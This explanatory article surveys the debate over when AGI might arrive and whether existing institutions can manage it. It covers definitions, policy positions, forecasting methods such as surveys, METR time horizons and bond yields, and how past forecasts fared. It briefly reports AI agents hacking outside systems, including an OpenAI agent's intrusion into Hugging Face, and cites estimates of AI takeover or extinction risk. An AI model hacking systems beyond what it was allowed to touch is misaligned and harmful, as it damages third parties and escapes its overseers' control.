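# Is AGI a Distant Prospect That Existing Institutions Can Manage, or a Near-Term Risk That Needs New Measures?

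## What is in dispute, and who holds which view?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about when it will arrive and how dangerous it would be, and in 2026 the disagreement moved into national politics. That year an AI agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By September, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its own models hacking outside systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a serious slowdown. President Trump replied that the government already had ample power over the companies, as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

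People disagree about when AI will reach a given level of ability, and about whether existing laws, agencies and market pressures can contain the risks. These disagreements are separate, but they are easily confused because some of the most vocal people either expect AGI soon and want new laws, or doubt it will come soon and want none. A lawyer who doesn't expect AGI until 2070 may still think current law is too weak for today's chatbots, and an engineer who expects it in 2028 may trust the courts to handle the risks.

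### What counts as AGI

A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without a definition of AGI, and definitions vary widely. The political scientist Jon Lindsay lists several in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025): human-level intelligence, better-than-human cognition in every area, competence in only the economically relevant kinds of thinking, and a new form of superintelligent life.

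OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The essayist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A stricter definition requires AI to be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Forecasters track a similar standard called TED-AI, for "top-expert-dominating", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* as AI that can do all digital tasks.

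On a literal reading, OpenAI's definition includes manual labour, since nursing and plumbing have economic value, so slow progress in robotics could delay AGI by this measure alone. Alexander excludes manual work, compares the AI with an ordinary jobholder, and lets it fail at one job in ten. The strictest version compares the AI with the best person in each field and allows almost no exceptions. An AI that could do the work of most accountants, but could not plan experiments as well as a leading chemist, would pass Alexander's test and fail the strictest one. Uneven abilities complicate these comparisons. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That is well beyond what top experts had managed, but it doesn't show whether the same model could run a payroll department for a year.

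Alexander's forecasts show how much a predicted date can depend on the milestone chosen, even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. He gives a median date for AGI and a median gap between AGI and each of several later milestones.

| Milestone | Alexander's median | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2034 |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years after AGI | 2038 |
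| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 10 years after AGI | 2044 |
| AI, given labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year | 10 years after AGI | 2044 |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 10 years after AGI | 2044 |

The last column adds one median to another. This is an approximation, and the true medians are probably somewhat later because the gaps have long tails. Still, Alexander's forecast could accurately be reported as 2034, 2038 or 2044, depending on the definition of AGI. His uncertainty within a single definition is even larger, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, a spread of 18 years. He also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that revises its numbers every few months, so the spacing between his dates is more informative than the dates themselves.

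Company heads often speak more loosely in public. An NDTV round-up reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2029 or 2030, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI gives a date of 2028. But Altman was talking about "superintelligence", which in the usual technical sense means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI. Federal usage is now different, however. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by Trump on 29 September 2026, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, so a federal reference to super intelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot.

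### The risks and the tools

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Usage varies here too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI, which excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Gowers does not know how worried he ought to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. To explain such a choice, he calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

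Present harms are injuries from AI products already in use, such as fraud, defamation, unsafe chatbot advice and discrimination. For example, *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* (Barrington, 2025) describes how users of Sora 2, a video app that OpenAI released in 2025, made thousands of deepfakes of real people, some without consent.

Existing tools are the laws, agencies and market pressures that were in place before anyone wrote rules for the most advanced AI. They can be blunt, as when the Commerce Department invoked export controls in June 2026, on national security grounds, to make Anthropic withdraw its latest models for a few weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites this as an example of using a law for a purpose Congress did not write it for. New measures are rules or bodies created for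 advanced AI, such as disclosure duties, mandatory testing before a model's release, licensing, pauses and treaties. The White House Accord, which six companies signed with Trump in September 2026, fits neither category neatly, since it concerns advanced AI but is voluntary and carries no penalties.

### Who holds which view

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the terms of the debate. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he treats AGI as an illusion that distorts digital governance and distracts the people working on it. If there is no coherent goal for machines to reach, there is no point in forecasting when they will reach it. The practical problems of AI then fall under the laws that already cover each use, such as copyright law for training data. Barrington reaches a similar legal conclusion in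 a very different tone. She describes AGI as a futuristic vision, not a present reality, and regards waiting for it as an excuse for inaction. She wants governments to apply product-liability and safety law to AI now, and she accuses technology companies of promoting the idea that AI is unprecedented in order to escape those laws. People who believe ordinary law is adequate may therefore want it enforced vigorously, or may want to be left alone.

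Another position accepts that AI will transform society but doubts that it will do so quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving fast, but expect the effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think these institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They consider alignment (training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) only one part of defence, and want resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, to become central. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of supposing that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, while defenders of the status quo wrongly treat today's professions and procedures as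 fixed. For example, they agree that clinical trials will slow down AI-designed drugs, but ask how trials could be made faster.

The AI Futures Project expects the decisive change much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone concerns AI research, so the forecast does not give a date for AGI under any of the three definitions above. The group also wants government to act. Its blog carries tentative proposals from August 2026 for domestic regulation of how fast American developers proceed, and testimony that its member Daniel Kokotajlo gave to a Senate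 subcommittee the following month.

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants a pause in AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will settle the outcome. He does not claim the figure is precise; it reflects his judgement that the most basic disagreements about AI safety will remain open until it is too late to change course. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, also gives about even odds, but of an AI takeover, and on the assumption that developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes for better odds, but considers the risk exceptionally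 high even with realistic policy responses and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

Jensen Huang and the Trump administration oppose new restrictions. Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios (2026) that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that scaring people away from AI was the greater danger. He asked policymakers not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that have not materialised. In September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with his remark weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because Huang puts the responsibility on each company. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that plenty of laws exist and that government should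 apply them, and he mentioned civil and criminal liability. He also said that if laboratories truly cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", which is harsher than much of what advocates of new rules propose.

Trump's version rests on presidential power and competition with China. On 14 September he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. CBS News found it unclear which rules he meant, though they may include the export controls used against Anthropic in June. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation seemed to him a bit like a "Trojan horse". Huang has similarly suggested that some companies hope for rules that favour them. His own company, Nvidia, has a commercial interest too, since it sells the laboratories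 their chips. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known attack and now owned by Nvidia, also supports relying on existing law. According to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he said that cyber law already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting.

Others want new laws without expecting AGI soon. The Truthout opinion article *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* argues that nobody has built superintelligence and that the main threat is the spread of ordinary systems that companies falsely sell as intelligent. It blames decades of deregulation for weak laws. Ramzanali and Lenhart's proposal also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. They want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data protection, because rules for a handful of AI companies would not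 address the older problems with search engines, app stores and data brokers.

| View of AGI | Existing tools, properly applied, are enough | Existing institutions need serious reform | New laws or bodies are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, ill-defined or not a present reality | Mueller; Barrington | | Truthout |
| Capabilities improve fast, effects spread slowly | | Kapoor and colleagues | |
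| AGI or superhuman AI is near | | | Lifland and colleagues; Irving; Christiano |
| The case does not depend on a date | Huang; Trump; Delangue | | Ramzanali and Lenhart |

One cell is empty because no one cited here argues that AGI is a few years away and that present law can handle it, though a person could consistently believe both. Huang and Trump are not placed there because their objections to new rules concern enforcement, competition and the motives of the companies asking for them, and depend little on whether AGI is a few years or thirty years away.

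The rows also overlap more than a table can show. In Alexander's median forecast, AI surpasses human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy, which combines a fairly early date with slow diffusion. The forecasters and the sceptics of rapid change have also looked for common ground. In November 2025 *Asterisk* magazine published an article on what *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has in common with *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor first set out their position. The project's blog lists the article.

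## How do forecasters date AGI, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of AGI, or something like it, anywhere from 2027 to 2098. Part of the spread exists because forecasters are predicting different milestones, and automating every occupation is much harder than automating one company's programmers. The rest exists because they use different methods. Some survey AI researchers or combine predictions from experienced forecasters, others extend a measured trend, and a few economists look for signs of AGI in long-term interest rates.

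### Asking researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the third survey, defines this as the point at which unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes only aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as eligibility for a jury.

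In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2061, and in 2022 the date was only two years earlier, 2059. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The expected wait was 45 years in the 2016 survey and 18 years in the 2024 survey.

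When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the combined answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for every task. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide, though definitions and wording may explain part of it. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the date researchers expect is using only one of the two answers, and the other would support the view that AGI is distant.

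Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a single date, an analyst has to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then merge the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the fourth survey, heard back from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. People who worry about AI may be keener to answer, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives reasons to think this matters little: the invitation does not mention risk, respondents are paid, and very few drop out once they start. Some known gaps in the sample would make the combined date too late. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Staff at frontier developers,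 the companies that train the most capable models, are probably scarce in the sample too, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds names. The group recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll suggests that many researchers now see AGI as close or already here, but it doesn't update the 2042 figure,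 because its sample is small and its definition is much looser than AI Impacts'.

### Platforms and panels

A much-quoted question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise a forecast, is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To qualify, a single system must pass for human during two hours of hostile questioning, average 90% on exam questions from dozens of academic subjects, solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari. During 2025, the median forecast was in the early 2030s.

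Forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers the day a new model appears, which is an advantage over any survey. But this question partly measures progress in robotics. It could stay open even if AI took over most office work, because no robot was dexterous enough or because nobody had run the tests.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gathers forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80%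 chance that such a system would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they give a 20% chance that it does not. Accounting for that chance, their answers imply roughly a 20% probability of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If AGI does arrive this century, they give a 75% probability that it comes by 2065. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065, the overall probability would pass 50% in about 2057.

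The wording also complicates these forecasts. Panellists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so each answer mixes a view about AI with a view about the other panellists. Similar wording caused confusion over an earlier LEAP question, on whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected this after criticism, and its *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. For AGI, the wording probably pushes the date later, since a majority may take years to form after the first experts are convinced.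 About a fifth of researchers already think AGI exists on Cybernews' looser definition.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Many of the forecasts that put AGI sooner rely on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a second to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours. METR estimated how long each task takes a human expert, ran the models on the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, about five minutes for GPT-4, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet,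 from early 2025. By February 2026 the longest horizon was about 12 hours.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster chooses a target and a doubling time. Suppose the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 2,000 ÷ 12, or about 167, which takes about 7.4 doublings. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 52 months, in mid-2030. Since 2024, the horizon has doubled closer to every four months, and at that rate it would reach 2,000 hours after 30 months, in mid-2028.

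The forecast date depends as much on the target horizon and the required success rate as on the doubling time. Second Thoughts observes that most jobs don't require much planning more than a month ahead. At 50% success, a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would arrive in May 2027 at the faster doubling rate or spring 2028 at the slower one. But an employer would hardly accept failure half the time. At 80% success, the best horizon in May 2026 was just over three hours. Reaching a working year would take 9.3 more doublings, until mid-2029 at the faster rate or late 2031 at the slower one.

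Nobody knows how long the faster rate will last. Some of the extra speed after 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could multiply this training quickly while it was a small part of their computing bill, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. Astral Codex Ten lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the reasons AGI could come later than Alexander's median. AI that speeds up AI research would tend to make AGI come sooner.

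A model with a 2,000-hour horizon might still fall well short of AGI. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, where models are strongest. They have clear instructions, and most can be scored automatically. METR rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any tasks involve persuading a colleague or bargaining with a supplier. METR found similar results for tidier and messier tasks within this range, which is some evidence that the trend extends to less orderly work, but most office work falls outside the range. Abilities may also improve at different speeds, so fast progress in programming is weak evidence of fast progress in management.

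### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project also began with time horizons. Its AI Futures Model simulates how computing power, human researchers and AI labour drive progress. The first milestone it dates is the "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that using horizons to date this milestone has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards. The choice of required horizon is partly a matter of impressions. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80%-success horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That change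 alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the doubling time he was using.

The group has since also used AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, to estimate when the milestone will be reached. A simplified version of the uplift method starts from Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

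The starting figure for uplift is very uncertain. A METR experiment found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff produced an average of 4, though enthusiasts may overestimate uplift. Using 1.2 in the same calculation moves the date to spring 2029, and using 4 moves it to September 2027. The group's three methods gave similar dates, which its members found somewhat encouraging, but the same few people chose the assumptions for all three.

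The project's published dates moved later in 2025 and have moved earlier three times since.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in the scenario *AI 2027* | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027 | During 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
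| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The first row is not comparable with the next three. *AI 2027* described the course its authors thought most likely, and the most likely date can be well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The December and April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which attributes the April change mainly to new models that kept to the faster time-horizon trend. The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagree about late dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

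The last row uses a harder milestone than the rows above it, since a superhuman AI researcher replaces a company's scientists as well as its programmers. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave even odds of such a researcher before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters expected one in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. This third milestone is the closest to AGI, so the group was giving roughly even odds of AGI within about 14 months.

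METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed was the main reason for the November change. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute so much by that date. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These later dates seem to me the safer reading of the same evidence, because the February date relies on futures the model had considered very unlikely, and the group has not firmly concluded what the model got wrong.

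### What interest rates suggest

Investors also forecast, at least implicitly, whenever they lend money for decades. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that a widely expected AGI would raise long-term interest rates whether it turned out well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers must pay more. In the standard textbook formula, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

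r = ρ + γg + x

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and x is the yearly risk of extinction.

For example, if ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth jumped to 20%, the rate would be 21%. A 30-year bond's yield reflects the average rate expected over its life, so if investors expected ten years of 2% growth followed by 20 years of 20% growth, the yield would be about 15%. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5% in 2025, so bond investors as a whole were not expecting such growth.

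But the method is poor at detecting whether investors see explosive growth as possible but unlikely. If they gave it a probability of 10%, the yield in this example would rise only from 3% to 3.3%, a change that a shift in government borrowing could easily mask. A probability of 50% would raise it to about 5.2%. Low yields are therefore evidence that investors don't generally expect explosive growth or extinction within a couple of decades, but they reveal little about whether investors see a 10% risk. Yields also depend on AGI's expected effects, so they would barely change if investors expected AGI to take 30 years to spread through the economy. And investors can be wrong, as other careful forecasters of AI recently have been.

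### The record since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he later joined the LEAP panel, so he was assessing his own forecasts as well as other people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
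| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

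Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most panellists, so the typical panellist missed by more than he did. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The time-horizon forecast became outdated especially quickly. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

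Other comparisons are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected the best model in 2025 to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best model scored 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament on several kinds of existential risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

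#### Mathematics

Forecasters erred most about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven famous questions. LEAP's experts were more hopeful, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd gave this outcome a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

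In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI published further mathematical results on 6 October and mentioned future releases. By then, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

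The researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the date. They expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2042, and to solve a great open problem 12 years after that. AI solved such a problem first, which they had expected to be harder, and it still could not do every human task. This weakens the case for the survey's 2042 date, since the people who gave it misjudged how AI's abilities would develop. But it also weakens any argument that AGI must be close because AI has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians. A computer can check a proof, and most other work can't be checked in a similar way.

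#### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which contained many dated predictions. They found in February that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. As more data came in, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. At 65%, the scenario's passage from automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

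The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic's was around $65 billion, while the scenario had the leading company at $38 billion. Time horizons either kept pace with the forecast or lagged by a third, depending on the comparison, because the original graph contained an error. The overall grade is 65% when averaged across categories and 75% when averaged across individual predictions. Even 65% is impressive for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. However, the predictions graded so far cover the years before AI takes over AI research, and the scenario's most dramatic claims are about what happens afterwards.

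### From benchmarks to dates

AI progress has beaten forecasts for eighteen months, which counts against some late dates for AGI. Anyone who put AGI in the 2050s because they expected progress to stall in 2025 now needs another reason for that date. The results also favour forecasters who trusted the faster trend after 2024. Todd says his early forecasts often assumed a rate between that trend and the slower one before it, and that this was a main cause of his errors.

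How far forecasters should move their AGI dates after a surprising result depends on what they think AI still lacks. Suppose two people both expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, and both put AGI in 2045. If the first chose that date because she thought AI reasoned poorly, the 94% score should bring it forward by years. If the second chose it because he thought AI could not learn on the job as an employee does, he has hardly any reason to change it. Neither can learn much more from FrontierMath, since a model at 94% has little room left to improve.

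The forecasts that AI progress has beaten are also less independent than they look. The same few models produced the scores in mathematics and programming and earned the revenue, so the five surprises may amount to one surprise about a single period of progress. People who forecast well over two years also may not forecast well over eight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats this as an open question, which the institute hopes to answer when more of its tournament's questions resolve in 2030. There is no comparable record for forecasts of AGI in 2050.

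The limited record of long-range AGI predictions includes some famous failures. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. He had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he expected programs to master the rest of human thinking in the same way. More recently, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and join the workforce as agents that year. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its score of one in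 five doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general. A tally of hits and misses also counts Simon's forecast, whose deadline passed in 1985, the same as one that was only a few months too early.

The forecasters who were much too slow on mathematics and revenue have been about right on growth and jobs. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026, AI had had no large effect on GDP or employment. That fits Alexander's expectation of a long delay between AI being able to do most office work and actually doing it. It fits equally well with today's AI lacking something that most jobs require, and the two explanations imply very different dates for AGI. Expectations for AI's economic effects are rising. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026)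 describes a survey from April in which economists, technology workers and professional forecasters expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, US growth would reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people worked.

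## Why do some hold that AGI is distant or not a coherent goal?

Many sceptics think today's AI lacks something that ordinary jobs require and that nobody yet knows how to provide. Others doubt that "AGI" describes anything a machine could achieve. New results can show whether AI lacks something, but they can't settle whether the goal makes sense.

### A threshold nobody can measure

Mueller makes a conceptual objection to AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that "general intelligence" does not refer to a measurable threshold, and that people who fear or hope for AGI misdescribe machine autonomy.

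Calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, but people don't call them intelligent. Engineers can keep adding skills to a machine, but it becomes "general" only at a threshold that somebody chooses, and some of the choices have been odd. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* discusses an agreement between OpenAI and its major investor Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Profits depend on pricing and competition as well as ability, so a mediocre chatbot with a monopoly could meet that standard even if a brilliant system given away for free could not.

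Conflicting reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis support Mueller. Elon Musk said it showed that superintelligence had arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, replied that even AGI had not arrived, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the work.

The objection is weaker against the definitions that careful forecasters use. For example, someone could check whether a commercial system meets the LEAP panel's standard. Its percentages are arbitrary, but so is a voting age of 18, and officials apply that without difficulty. Mueller could fairly answer that such a standard measures the replacement of office workers and leaves "intelligence" undefined, but that replacement is what matters for most decisions that depend on a forecast.

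On autonomy, he argues that people supply a machine's goals through training and instructions, so a system that does something unwanted has been poorly instructed and has not acquired a will of its own. He may well be right, but when an agent hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agent wanted anything.

### A technology like a market

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argue that a language model connects its user with the many authors whose text trained it. The user has the illusion of dealing only with a machine, but a researcher with the right access can trace an answer back to particular texts and their authors.

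They had set out the underlying theory a year earlier with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models condense the written record, much as a price condenses what a great many people know and want into one number and loses most of the detail. Election results and GDP figures do something similar. But according to the paper, such technologies work only because people have abilities of their own. People perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and choose new goals, and nobody expects the price system to start doing these things if it gets big enough.

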